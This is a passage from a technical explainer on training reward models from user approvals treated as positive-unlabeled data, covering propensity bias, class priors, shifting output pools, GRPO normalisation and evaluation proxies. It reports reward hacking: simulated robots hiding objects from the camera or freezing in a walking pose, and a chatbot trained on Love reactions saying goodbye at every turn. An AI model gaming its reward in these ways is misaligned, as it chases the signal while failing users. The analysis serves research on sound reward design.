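This is better evidence about ranking than R² is. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several responses to the same prompt and rescales their rewards, so a reward model gains little from having the right scale. ImplicitRM also came first on all three benchmarks with the other policy, Qwen3-Instruct-4B. But the judge counted refusals as safe, so a policy that refused every request would have scored 1. The comparison doesn't include the policies' scores before training or a test of whether they remained helpful.

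The safety task also differs from a product log. In the simulation, harmless responses received the approvals. Real users who ask for harmful instructions may be more likely to approve a response that provides them.

The experiments show that allowing for satisfied but silent users can produce a much better reward model than treating silence as disapproval, at least when all valued responses are about equally likely to draw an approval. They don't test whether ImplicitRM can correct for the effect of topic or style on how readily users approve.

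### How large a difference in approval rates settles a ranking

A developer who can't measure propensities may still be able to limit how much they vary. Suppose the highest propensity is at most G times the lowest. For two kinds of output, 1 and 2, the ratio of their value probabilities is

v₁ / v₂ = (approval rate 1 / approval rate 2) × (e₂ / e₁).

The last factor is at least 1 / G, so if the first approval rate is more than G times the second, users must value the first kind more. If the ratio is G or less, we can't tell from the log which kind they value more, because the first kind's propensity could be G times the second's. The approval rates in this section's log have a ratio of 2.4 / 1.8, or about 1.33, so they show that users value the first kind more only if G is below that ratio.

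In the original log, the approval rate was 4.5% for type A and 1.5% for type B, a ratio of 3. If G is 2, users value type A between 1.5 and 6 times as often as type B. If an audit also showed that users value 60% of all outputs, the two value probabilities would have to add up to 1.2, which would narrow the range further. Type A's probability would be between 0.72 and 1, enough to pass a filter that requires 70%, and type B's would be between 0.2 and 0.48.

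When data are limited, the lower confidence limit of the ratio must exceed G to establish the order. The original log has 2,250 and 750 approvals, a ratio of 3 with a 95% range of about 2.8 to 3.3. That whole range is above G = 2, so chance would not change the conclusion. With only 30 and 10 approvals, the ratio would still be 3, but the range would be about 1.5 to 6.1. Because that range extends below 2, the order would remain uncertain.

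A developer can't get G from the log, but can estimate it roughly by surveying a few contrasting kinds of output. In this section's example, the survey would give propensities of about 0.02 and 0.08, so G would have to be at least 4, and higher if the survey had missed a more extreme kind. At G = 4, even a threefold difference in approval rates would not show which type users value more. A developer who compares only responses to the same kind of prompt can use a smaller G, because differences between prompts cancel out, leaving only the effect of the response's style.

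## Training a model against the reward

The calculations so far apply to a fixed model whose outputs a developer has logged. Training a policy against the reward changes the outputs, because the policy learns to write more of whatever scores well. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how the score commonly keeps rising while real quality falls, and how the problem gets worse as the policy drifts from the reward model's training data.

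Retraining the reward model on the policy's recent outputs can reverse how it ranks outputs if the developer refreshes the unlabeled pool but keeps the old approvals. A developer may do this because new unlabeled outputs are readily available, while new approvals take time to arrive.

### How a moving pool reverses the ranking

In the original log, users approve 5% of the outputs they value, regardless of type. Type A supplies half of the outputs and 75% of the approvals. If training raises type A's share of the policy's outputs to 80%, users will value 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of outputs, up from 60%.

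With unlimited data, a model trained with the unbiased logistic loss predicts the assumed share times H(x)/F(x), where H is the distribution of the approvals and F is the distribution of the unlabeled pool.

| Approvals | Unlabeled pool | Assumed share | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old (75% A) | Old (50% A) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Old (75% A) | New (80% A) | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
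| Old (75% A) | New (80% A) | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.975 |
| New (92% A) | New (80% A) | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

With old approvals and a new pool, the reward model scores type B higher than type A, although users are three times as likely to value type A. Correcting the share to 0.78 raises both predictions by the same factor, so type B still scores higher.

The cause is easier to see if the prediction is written in terms of the two policies:

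prediction = (assumed share / old share) × v(x) × F_old(x) / F_new(x).

The last factor lowers the prediction for an output that has become more common. Type A now appears 1.6 times as often as before, so its prediction falls from 0.9 to 0.56. Type B appears 0.4 times as often, so its prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.75. In effect, the loss counts the extra type A outputs as evidence that users were ignoring type A, even though nobody had yet had a chance to approve them.

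The two predictions are equal when type A makes up 75% of the pool, which is also its share of the old approvals. The reward favors type A below that share and type B above it. A developer who kept refreshing the pool would therefore push the policy towards 75% type A, or make it swing back and forth around that figure. Users would value about 75% of the outputs, the same as after fine-tuning on the old approvals and less than the 87% from training once against the correct log-odds reward.

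With an assumed share of 0.6, the prediction for type B would reach 1 if type A grew to 85% of the pool, and type B's score would rise without limit. The developer could not detect the problem before then from the average prediction. At 80% type A, the average is 0.8 × 0.5625 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.6, which equals the assumed share, as it would if everything were working.

### Keeping approvals and outputs matched

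The simplest remedy is to pair each set of approvals with the outputs users could have approved at the time. A reward model trained on the old approvals and the old pool gives type A 0.9 and type B 0.3, and those values stay correct however often the policy writes each type. The developer can also merge two complete logs. If the improved policy produces another 100,000 outputs, the merged log has 130,000 type A outputs with 5,850 approvals and 70,000 type B outputs with 1,050. The approval rates are still 4.5% and 1.5%, as long as users are as inclined to tap the heart as before.

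Matching does not help with outputs that are missing from the old log. If the policy starts producing a third type, the old reward model has to estimate its value without any data on that type.

Another remedy is to reweight the old approvals so that they resemble approvals of the new policy's outputs. Each approval gets the weight F_new(x) / F_old(x), which is 1.6 for type A and 0.4 for type B. Using these weights with the old share of 0.6 restores the predictions of 0.9 and 0.3. The average weight of an approval is 0.75 × 1.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 1.3, so a developer who knows the old share can also calculate the new one as 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78.

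Hammoudeh and Lowd describe an earlier method of this kind, which estimates the weights by comparing the two unlabeled pools. It assumes that the value probability of each output has not changed and that the old pool contains every kind of output users valued in the new one. With language models, a developer can calculate the weight directly from a response's probability under each policy. But small differences multiply over a long text. If the new policy is 5% more likely to choose each of 200 successive tokens, the weight is about 17,000, so a few approvals could dominate the training.

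Methods designed for a changing class prior solve a different problem. In *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class-Prior Shift*, Nakajima and Sugiyama (2021) train a classifier without any class prior and use the new prior only when applying it. They assume that valued outputs look the same as before and have only become more or less common. A trained policy breaks that assumption, since type A now makes up 92% of valued outputs instead of 75%. Adjusting for a rise in the share of valued outputs from 0.6 to 0.78 would change the predictions from 0.9 and 0.3, which are still correct, to 0.96 and 0.50.

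Collecting fresh approvals avoids these assumptions and also covers new kinds of output. Cursor, a code-editor company, reported in 2026 that it trains its Composer model on user interactions with the current checkpoint and can produce a new one every five hours. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) follows a similar schedule but uses an expert model in place of users. Every few hundred steps, the latest policy answers all the training prompts, the expert grades the answers, and the reward model learns from these grades before training continues.

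Fresh approvals are slow to collect when few users react. At an approval rate of 0.1%, collecting 3,000 approvals for each version of the policy requires three million outputs from that version. Cursor's autocomplete model received over 400 million requests a day in 2025, and its data included rejected suggestions as well as accepted ones.

Successful training also makes bad outputs rarer, so their approval rate is harder to estimate. If type A made up 95% of a new log of 100,000 outputs, type B would receive only 75 approvals, and its estimated approval rate would have a margin of error of about 23% of the estimate. Sending a small part of the traffic to an older model would keep type B outputs in the log.

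### Positive-unlabeled rewards in robotics

The first full treatment of positive-unlabeled reward learning with a moving pool came from robotics. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) starts from *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL). GAIL trains a classifier to tell an expert's demonstrations from the robot's own attempts, and rewards the robot for attempts the classifier classifies as the expert's.

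GAIL treats every attempt by the robot as a failure, which is nearly true early in training. Once the robot starts to succeed, the classifier can distinguish the robot's attempts from the demonstrations only by irrelevant details, such as the lighting, and good attempts stop earning rewards. Xu and Denil instead treated the demonstrations as positive and the robot's attempts as unlabeled, and trained the classifier with Kiryo and colleagues' non-negative loss.

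The experiments used three simulated tasks: making a two-legged figure walk, lifting a banana-shaped object with a robot arm, and stacking one cube on another. The classifier's only input was camera images. There were 50 demonstrations for each of the first two tasks and 200 for stacking.

All versions walked nearly as well as the expert. On lifting, ordinary GAIL failed from the start, and a version with heavily altered training images did better. The non-negative version learned faster than both and came close to the expert. On stacking, the classifier in the improved GAIL began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The non-negative version outperformed the improved GAIL by a wide margin but did not reach the expert's level.

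#### Detecting unreliable rewards

Xu and Denil also applied the idea to a reward model trained on scored examples. Robots trained against that model alone found ways to exploit it. The walking figure held a walking pose without moving, and the lifting arm dropped the object where the camera couldn't see the gripper. In the stacking task, the arm hid all the objects from the camera.

To prevent this, a second classifier estimated whether the reward model was reliable in a given situation. Its positive examples were the situations with scores, and its unlabeled examples came from the robot's experience. If the classifier gave a probability of 0.5 or less, the robot received no reward.

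With the non-negative loss, this method did about as well on lifting as training on the true reward, and it converged to optimal performance on stacking. One comparison method took the lowest prediction from several reward models. Another used a reliability classifier that treated all the robot's experience as negative. On stacking, the classifier method did about as well at first but then deteriorated.

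A chatbot developer could use logged outputs as the positive examples and the policy's new outputs as the unlabeled ones. But replacing an unreliable reward with zero works only if rewards are never negative. The log-odds of a rare approval are usually well below zero, so a zero would raise the reward for unfamiliar outputs and encourage the policy to produce them. The developer would have to use probabilities as rewards or replace unreliable rewards with a suitably low value.

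#### Choosing the prior

On the lifting task, Xu and Denil varied the class prior and tested the classifier on separate sets of expert demonstrations and failed attempts. The classifier labelled everything a failure when the prior was low and everything a success when it was high. With a prior of 0.5, it classified both sets correctly, and the robot performed best.

The k·v(x) result explains the first error, and the floor in the non-negative loss allows the second when the assumed share is too high.

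Xu and Denil found the best share by trying several values. For imitation, they used 0.25 on walking, 0.5 on lifting and 0.7 on stacking. Such a search is possible in a simulator, which shows whether the robot lifted the object. A developer with only an approval log has no comparable measure of success.

At the end of training on the lifting task, the classifier marked about half of the robot's recent experience as successful, which matched the assumed share of 0.5. But this loss makes the average prediction match whatever share the developer assumes, so the agreement is weak evidence that half of the attempts succeeded.

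The share of successes should rise as the robot improves. Xu and Denil acknowledge that treating it as fixed "is not a strictly correct thing to do". They suggest varying it on a schedule or keeping a running estimate.

In the chatbot example, even a perfect running estimate would leave type B ahead. This problem probably didn't affect the robots because their successes and failures look very different. No expert demonstration ends with the banana on the floor, so the formula gives that outcome a score near zero no matter how common success becomes in the pool. Type B outputs, by contrast, make up a quarter of the old approvals even though they disappoint 70% of users.

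Xu and Denil also tested whether irrelevant differences between old and new data would mislead the classifier. They changed the shape of the other blocks on the table after collecting the lifting demonstrations, so the classifier could have told the demonstrations from the robot's own experience by their shape. The non-negative versions still outperformed those that treated the robot's experience as negative. Approvals of an earlier chatbot's replies have a similar weakness, since a reward model may recognise that chatbot's phrasing.

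### The offline follow-up

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) introduced ORIL, a method that avoids a changing pool of attempts by learning only from stored ones. ORIL trains a reward model on a few demonstrations and a large unlabeled set, uses it to score every stored attempt, and then trains a policy on the scored data. The reward model learns from only half of the unlabeled attempts, which reduces its tendency to memorise the ones it later scores.

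The ORIL experiments used a class prior of 0.5 throughout. In the four robot-arm tasks, about 25% of the 8,000 stored attempts succeeded, so the assumed share of successes was about double the true share if each attempt counts once. The loss counted individual moments, though, and the share may differ for those. ORIL nevertheless scored 20–100% higher than policies that copied the demonstrations or all the stored data.

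Several features of the method may have made it tolerant. Its version of the loss has no floor, so when success and failure are easy to tell apart, training still drives successes towards 1 and failures towards 0 even if the share is overstated. The policy also learned from an action only if a second model predicted that the action would earn more than the policy's own choice. Doubling every reward would not change that comparison.

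The positive-unlabeled correction improved the results in most cases. Without it, the average return fell from 214 to 173 on a sliding task and from 257 to 232 on a banana-stacking task. On one of the four arm tasks, leaving it out did not hurt the results.

Żołna and colleagues also doubled the unlabeled data for four other tasks by adding poor attempts, while keeping the prior at 0.5. Returns held steady or rose on two tasks and fell by 13% and 27% on the other two. The added attempts changed the true share that the prior is meant to match, but they also gave the policy worse data to learn from, so the losses can't be attributed to the prior alone.

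Later robotics research has applied positive-unlabeled learning mainly to stored data. *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2023) sets the share of positives to 0.4% by hand. *Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2024) learns reusable skills from a few expert demonstrations and many that are easier to collect. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Domain-Unlabeled Data* (2024), the positives are experiences known to come from the environment of interest, and the unlabeled data mix several environments. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) uses the non-negative loss when training agents to reach specified goals. The share of positives stays constant in a fixed dataset, but the developer still has to know it.

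### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

Meta has trained a chatbot on approvals from real users. Han and colleagues trained a reward model in 2025 to predict whether a response would get a "Love" reaction, and counted every response without one as negative. About 0.1% of messages had a reaction, so they resampled the data to get a million examples, 10% of which had a reaction.

Resampling multiplies the odds of every prediction by about 111, so a response with a 0.1% chance of a reaction scores 10%, and one with a 1% chance scores 53%. The responses keep the same order, and a developer who knows the factor can reverse the change. Resampling does not correct for satisfied users who stay silent. Assuming a class prior of 10%, by contrast, would treat some of the silent responses as valued.

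The model predicted reactions well. On later conversations, it scored a response with a reaction above one without 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also compared the model's average score on 10,000 prompts with the change in live reactions for ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for Love reactions. The correlation was 0.95, but with only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.99.

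They then trained three policies with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted Love reactions. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three, and only the weight on Love reactions changed. For each prompt, the policy wrote four responses and learned from the one with the highest score. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
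|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Love reactions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average predicted Love score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

The moderate version's gain is uncertain, with a 95% range of about 1% to 19%. The aggressive version's gain is clearer, at 19% to 37%. Most of the improvement came in emotional conversations, such as role-play and relationship support.

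Han and colleagues report the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages depend on an arbitrary zero point because the helpfulness model was trained on pairwise comparisons. The differences in score are more informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.25 means that people would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time.

The aggressive policy sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even when the user had not tried to end the conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a Love reaction, because users often gave one at the end of a pleasant conversation. Those reactions may have been for earlier answers rather than the farewell. Both policies trained on Love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

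In this case, predicted scores rose by 18% and 33%, and live reactions rose as predicted, within sampling error. The reward model was still predicting reactions as it was trained to, so the policy was not getting higher scores by exploiting errors in those predictions. But the increase in hearts did not mean that the conversations had improved.

Meta was more cautious about such signals in later work. *CharacterFlywheel* describes experiments with models that predict Love reactions, thumbs ratings and whether the user replies within ten minutes. In the end, the developers used only the thumbs-up and reply predictions, and only to select training examples. A reply signal has roughly the opposite bias to a Love reaction, since it penalises a farewell even when the user has finished.

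### What a corrected prior could fix

If propensity were constant, the right class prior would turn Meta's predictions into value probabilities. Developers could then set a meaningful threshold, such as 70% satisfaction, and weigh satisfaction against helpfulness on a clearer basis.

Correcting the prior would not change which of four responses to a prompt scored highest, because it rescales predictions without reordering them. The scale could still affect training, because the published version of the algorithm Meta used gives the winning response more weight if it beats a reference answer by a large margin.

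The goodbyes would therefore remain. Under constant propensity, a message that is twice as likely to draw a heart must also be twice as likely to satisfy the user. If users value 60% of all messages, they would have to value 120% of those containing "bye", which is impossible. So if users value more than half of all messages, value alone can't explain the doubling, and people must approve farewells more readily. To correct for that, a developer would need to know how much more readily, which can't be worked out from the class prior. The same applies to the more cheerful tone if users give hearts to cheerful answers more readily than to plain answers they value equally.

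Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalised a chatbot for properly refusing a request, because users seldom give refusals a heart. Some users may accept a refusal without reacting to it, in which case a propensity correction would help. Others want the forbidden answer and are dissatisfied without it. Even a perfect estimate of their satisfaction would penalise the refusal, so the developer needs a separate safety reward. Filtering unsafe conversations out of the training data brought only marginal improvement at Meta.

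A better prior also would not help the reward model recognise errors. Han and colleagues found it poor at telling factual answers from false ones. They suggest rewarding predicted Love reactions only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the two rewards together. This might let the trained model say goodbye when the conversation is over and prevent it from doing so elsewhere.

### Normalising rewards within a prompt

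Some training algorithms remove differences between prompts automatically. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Wang and colleagues used for their safety tests of ImplicitRM, replaces the reward r of each response to a prompt with

(r − average reward for the prompt) / standard deviation of the rewards for the prompt.

In the earlier example, the propensity is 8% for coding answers and 2% for small talk. For each kind of prompt, the policy writes three responses, with value probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The reward in the table is the predicted approval rate.

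| | Coding | Small talk |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates | 7.2%, 4.8%, 2.4% | 1.8%, 1.2%, 0.6% |
| After subtracting the average | +2.4, 0, −2.4 points | +0.6, 0, −0.6 points |
| After also dividing by the standard deviation | +1.22, 0, −1.22 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |

Propensity multiplies every reward for a prompt by the same number, so it multiplies the differences and their standard deviation by that number too. Dividing the differences by their standard deviation cancels it. The effect of a wrong class prior cancels for the same reason, as long as no prediction reaches 1.

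When the reward is a probability, subtracting the average still leaves coding prompts with four times as much influence as small talk. With log-odds rewards, the two have nearly equal influence after the subtraction, because their reward gaps are already almost equal.

Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges differences that are only noise. Three equally good coding answers with predicted approval rates of 4.81%, 4.80% and 4.79% would also receive +1.22, 0 and −1.22. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) omits the division for this reason when training a model to judge pairs of answers. In 78% of its groups, all the sampled judgments chose the same answer and differed mainly in small details of their scores. A developer who omitted the division for an approval reward would not remove the prompt-level differences.

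#### Using only the order

*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses only the order of the responses. The best response to a prompt gets +2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. This removes any distortion that preserves the order within a prompt. For example, if propensity rose in proportion to value, GRPO would give the middle response above −0.20 instead of 0, but GOPO would still give the three responses +2, 0 and −2.

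In Choi and colleagues' tests on summaries and chat, models trained on ranks earned higher rewards than models trained with GRPO, and a language model usually picked their answers over those of the GRPO models at the same stage of training. Some of that advantage may come from larger training steps, because with eight responses per prompt, as in these tests, ranks give an average squared training signal about 1.7 times as large as GRPO's. The reward model was trained on pairs of responses rather than approvals.

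#### Combining several rewards

When approvals are only one part of the reward, it matters whether the developer normalizes the approval reward before adding the other parts or normalizes the total afterwards. Suppose the developer adds a helpfulness reward that favors the third response over the first by 0.03. For coding, the approval reward favors the first response by 0.048, so the first has the higher total. For small talk, the approval reward favors the first by only 0.012, so the third has the higher total. Normalizing the totals cannot undo this, because the two responses already rank differently for coding and small talk.

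*JudgePanel* (2026) normalises each reward within the prompt, multiplies it by its weight, and adds the results. In this example, this would keep the relative influence of approval and helpfulness the same on both kinds of prompt.

#### Differences in style

Normalisation cannot cancel a propensity to approve that differs between responses to the same prompt. In the log where type B draws approval more readily, the approval rates are 1.8% for type A and 2.4% for type B. If the policy writes two responses of each type to a prompt, GRPO gives each type A response an advantage of −1 and each type B response an advantage of +1. The reward model's error in favour of type B is small, but normalisation scales it up, and training pushes the policy strongly towards type B. Likewise, if users approve a cheerful goodbye more readily than an ordinary answer to the same prompt, normalising the rewards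 will not stop the policy from learning to write the goodbye.

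## Checking the reward model without recorded disapprovals

A developer would normally test a reward model by checking how well its scores separate outputs that users valued from outputs that they did not. An approval log does not identify any outputs in the second group.

Researchers seldom face this problem because most test their methods on data they have altered themselves. Saunders and Freitas (2022), in *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers*, reviewed 51 papers proposing such methods. In 42 of them, the researchers took a fully labeled dataset, hid some of the positive labels during training, and kept all the labels for testing. Five other papers reported F1 scores on genuinely unlabeled data without mentioning that the scores were estimates that relied on constant propensity.

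### Accuracy, given the class prior

A developer who knows the class prior π can estimate how often a filter is right. The valued outputs it passes make up π times its pass rate among approvals. The outputs it is right to reject are all its rejections minus the valued outputs among them. Adding the two gives

accuracy = 2π × (share of approvals passed) + (share of all outputs rejected) − π.

The final π is the same for every model, so Wang and colleagues leave it out in their 2025 benchmark and call the rest *proxy accuracy*. They prove that, when propensity is constant, the model with the higher expected proxy accuracy also has the higher true accuracy.

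In the original log, users approve 5% of the outputs they value. A filter that passes type A and rejects type B passes 75% of approved outputs and rejects half of all outputs. Its estimated accuracy is 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.8, which matches its true accuracy.

The check detects memorisation well, as long as the developer holds some of the log out of training. The network described earlier memorised all the approvals it trained on and gave everything else a very low score. The formula gives it an accuracy of 157% on its training data, but 40% on held-out data, where it rejects every output.

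But the check can't reveal a wrong class prior. If the developer assumes a share of 0.3, the estimated accuracy is 65% for the good filter and 70% for a filter that rejects everything. The developer would then choose the useless filter, which is right only 40% of the time.

The estimate is also imprecise when approvals are rare. If the developer holds out a fifth of the log, that fifth contains about 600 approvals, so the margin of error is about 4 percentage points.

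### Ranking, without the class prior

Checking a ranking doesn't require the class prior. The *proxy AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen approved output scores higher than a randomly chosen output from all traffic, with ties counting as half. With probability 1 − π, the second output is one that its user did not value, and the approved output wins with a probability equal to the true AUC. Otherwise both outputs are valued, and under constant propensity each is equally likely to win. Hence

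proxy AUC = (1 − π) × AUC + π / 2.

In the original log, the true AUC of 0.8125 therefore appears as 0.4 × 0.8125 + 0.3 = 0.625. Even a model that separated valued outputs from the rest perfectly would get only 0.7, so a low figure does not necessarily mean the model is poor. If the developer compares approvals with the 97,000 leftovers instead of all traffic, the share in the formula becomes 0.588 and the result is 0.629.

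Under constant propensity, a higher expected proxy AUC means a higher true AUC, whatever the value of π. Differences between models are smaller in the proxy, which rises by only 0.4 points for each one-point improvement in true AUC. With 600 held-out approvals, the proxy has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, which corresponds to 4.3 points of true AUC.

The check fails when users are more likely to approve some kinds of valued output than others. In the biased log, they approve 2% of the type A outputs they value and 8% of the type B outputs they value, so 57% of the approvals are for type B.

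| Ranking | True AUC | Proxy AUC, original log | Proxy AUC, biased log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A above B (correct) | 0.8125 | 0.625 | 0.464 |
| B above A | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.536 |

A developer who used the biased log to choose between the two models would pick the wrong one. Holding out more data would not help, because the held-out approvals have the same bias as those used in training.

Proxy accuracy also fails on this log, even with the correct class prior. It estimates an accuracy of 41% for the filter that passes only type A (the true figure is 80%), 59% for the filter that passes only type B (the true figure is 20%), and 60% for a filter that passes everything, which is correct.

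### Calibration

The usual measure of whether a model's probabilities are accurate is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the shares of outputs that turn out to be positive. *Estimating Expected Calibration Error for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Kiryo, Futami and Sugiyama, 2026) introduced the first estimator of this error for positive and unlabeled data. In the paper's experiments, the new estimator performed about as well as the ordinary one did with full labels.

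In the running example, the approvals and the correct class prior together imply a value probability of 0.9 for type A, so a prediction of 0.7 would be 0.2 too low. Such a gap could arise if the developer stopped training too early or the network was too simple.

A developer who uses the same wrong share for training and checking will not notice the mistake. With an assumed share of 0.3, the model predicts 0.45 for type A and the approvals also imply 0.45, so the model looks perfectly calibrated.

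### What the 2025 benchmark found

Wang and colleagues studied these proxies because many published methods had relied on a validation set with labeled negatives, for example to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Someone who had those negatives could simply train on them. The paper cites Self-PU, Robust-PU and LaGAM as examples but doesn't count how many methods did this.

The benchmark compares 17 methods on two sets of photographs, one of handwritten digits and one of letters. Wang and colleagues made two tasks from each dataset by changing which classes counted as positive. For each method, they tried 10 random combinations of settings on each of three splits of the data and measured performance every 100 training steps. They selected the best version of the model by proxy accuracy, by proxy AUC and, for comparison, by accuracy on true labels.

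Most methods did not need the negative labels. On the first task with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, selecting by proxy accuracy instead of true accuracy lowered accuracy by less than three points for every method except Holistic-PU, which dropped from 81.8% to 50.2%, no better than guessing.

Choosing a filter by proxy AUC was risky. On the same task, it selected a version of the P³MIX-E method that had a true AUC of 0.926 but classified every image as positive. On one task with ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, it selected a version of the variational method that had an AUC of 0.82 but found fewer than 0.1% of the positives. A developer who needs a filter should select by proxy accuracy, or rank with one model and set the threshold separately.

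No method was best on every task. When models were selected by proxy accuracy, each of the four photograph tasks had a different winner: Dist-PU; Kato, Teshima and Honda's method; P³MIX-C; and Garg and colleagues' training loop. Dist-PU had the highest accuracy on the first CIFAR-10 task, at 87.1%, but was more than six percentage points behind the winner on the second. A developer therefore can't choose a method just because it did best in a published comparison.

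The benchmark also measures how many percentage points of accuracy two-sample methods lose on a single log if the developer doesn't add the approvals back to the unlabeled data. The table gives these losses for models selected by proxy accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, task 1 | CIFAR-10, task 2 | ImageNette, task 1 | ImageNette, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased risk | 5.7 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 12.2 |
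| Non-negative risk | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Variational loss | 1.5 | 0.7 | 21.1 | 5.9 |
| Dist-PU | 5.4 | −0.9 | 1.6 | −3.5 |

Dist-PU did slightly worse with the correction on two tasks, although Wang and colleagues describe the correction's benefit as consistent. Dist-PU's results on those tasks varied so much between splits that the difference may be due to chance. Without the correction, the two-sample methods became less accurate as the researchers labeled more of the positives, so skipping it should reduce accuracy much less for a product whose users approve only 5% of what they value.

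Every positive in this benchmark had the same chance of receiving a label, so the results don't show how the proxies perform on biased approvals. In *PU-BENCH*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the selection bias in 2,880 evaluations of 18 methods on eight datasets. But according to Wang and colleagues, Chen and Zhang's team assumed a validation set with true labels, so their study doesn't test the proxies either.

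### Testing for constant propensity

Since both proxies depend on constant propensity, it would be useful to test that assumption on the log. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* proposes a way to do this. Under constant propensity, approved outputs should look like a random sample of valued ones, so the test compares them with a reconstructed set of valued outputs:

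1. Train a classifier to predict approvals, and rank the unlabeled outputs by its predictions.
2. Combine the approved outputs with the highest-ranked unlabeled ones until they make up a share π of the log. Treat this set as the valued outputs.
3. Draw artificial approvals from the set at random, giving every output the same chance, and measure how much their features differ from those of the whole set. The researchers repeated this 300 times.
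4. Measure the same difference for the real approvals. If fewer than 5% of the artificial samples differ from the set by at least as much, reject constant propensity.

The paper proves that the test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time if the reconstructed set contains exactly the outputs users value. An exact reconstruction requires a correct class prior and almost no overlap between the outputs users value and those they don't.

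In the running example, the two groups overlap and the test gives the wrong answer. With the correct share of 0.6, the reconstructed set has 60,000 outputs: all 50,000 of type A and 10,000 of type B. Type A is 83% of this set but only 75% of the real approvals. With 3,000 approvals, that gap is about 12 times the standard error, so the developer would reject constant propensity even though it holds. If users instead approved 5% of the type A outputs they value and 3% of the type B outputs they value, type A would make up 83% of approvals, as in the reconstructed set, and the developer would wrongly accept constant propensity.

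The test is uninformative here if the class prior comes from an estimator that relies on irreducibility. For the biased log, such an estimator gives 0.875. The reconstructed set then contains all 50,000 type B outputs and 37,500 of type A, so 57% of it is type B, the same share as among the approvals. The test would show no bias, even though users approve type B four times as readily as type A.

The paper's experiments used a much higher labeling rate than a product log has, with half of all positives labeled in the main results. The researchers recommend the version of the test that compares each feature's distribution separately, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This version kept false alarms within the 5% limit on all seven real datasets. It detected the bias 57% to 100% of the time when the chance of a label depended strongly on one feature, and 24% to 100% of the time when the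 dependence was weaker. Assuming too high a class prior often caused too many false alarms.

*Identifying Labeling Mechanism in Positive–Unlabeled Learning under Unknown Class Prior* (He, Liang and Liu, 2026) removes the need to know the share. Its method builds several sets of likely positives, each with a different limit on the proportion of negatives, tests each set, and combines the results. The method still requires examples that are recognisably positive. In the running example, even type A outputs disappoint one user in ten, so a developer who knew only the type of each output could not assemble a large set with, say, 5% negatives.

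Constant propensity can explain any set of approval rates, so a test that uses only the log must assume something about which outputs users value to detect bias. That assumption may be reasonable when the classes are nearly separable, as they are for photographs of cats and dogs. For satisfaction with a chatbot's answers, a test that rejects constant propensity gives a reason to investigate, but a pass is only weak evidence that propensity is constant.

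### A stratified audit

Saunders and Freitas consider it ideal to train on real unlabeled data and then find the true labels of the unlabeled examples, or at least of those the model predicts are probably positive. Checking only the highest-scoring outputs would reveal part of the problem in the biased log. A model trained on that log with constant propensity and the correct share of 0.6 predicts that 69% of users value type B, but a survey would find 30%. The developer still would not learn that type A, which the model scores lower, is three times as likely to satisfy users.

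A better design is an audit that samples outputs at random within every type, whether or not they drew an approval, and tests the model's predictions for each type separately. With 200 ratings of each type, the margins of error are about 4 points for type A and 6 for type B, so the audit's estimates would typically fall between 0.86 and 0.94 for type A and between 0.24 and 0.36 for type B. Reducing the margin for type B to 4 points would take about 500 ratings of that type.

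#### Comparing predictions with ratings

Dividing each prediction by the share of users who said they were satisfied helps identify what went wrong. The table assumes the audit finds exactly 0.9 and 0.3.

| How the developer trained the model | Predictions, A and B | Prediction divided by audited value, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Original log, correct share | 0.90, 0.30 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Original log, assumed share 0.3 | 0.45, 0.15 | 0.50, 0.50 |
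| Original log, assumed share 0.667 | 1.00, 0.33 | 1.11, 1.11 |
| Biased log, correct share | 0.51, 0.69 | 0.57, 2.29 |
| Old approvals with a new policy's outputs, assumed share 0.6 | 0.56, 0.75 | 0.63, 2.50 |

If the ratio is the same for every type but isn't 1, the developer has assumed the wrong share and can correct it by rescaling. Rescaling won't help if the ratio differs between types. In that case, either propensity varies between types, or the approvals and the unlabeled outputs come from different policies. The developer can check for the second cause by comparing the dates of the approvals and the unlabeled outputs.

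With 200 ratings per type, the audit would catch all these errors, though barely in the third row, where the prediction of 1 for type A is clearly above the audited range but the prediction of 0.33 for type B is inside it.

#### Measuring propensities

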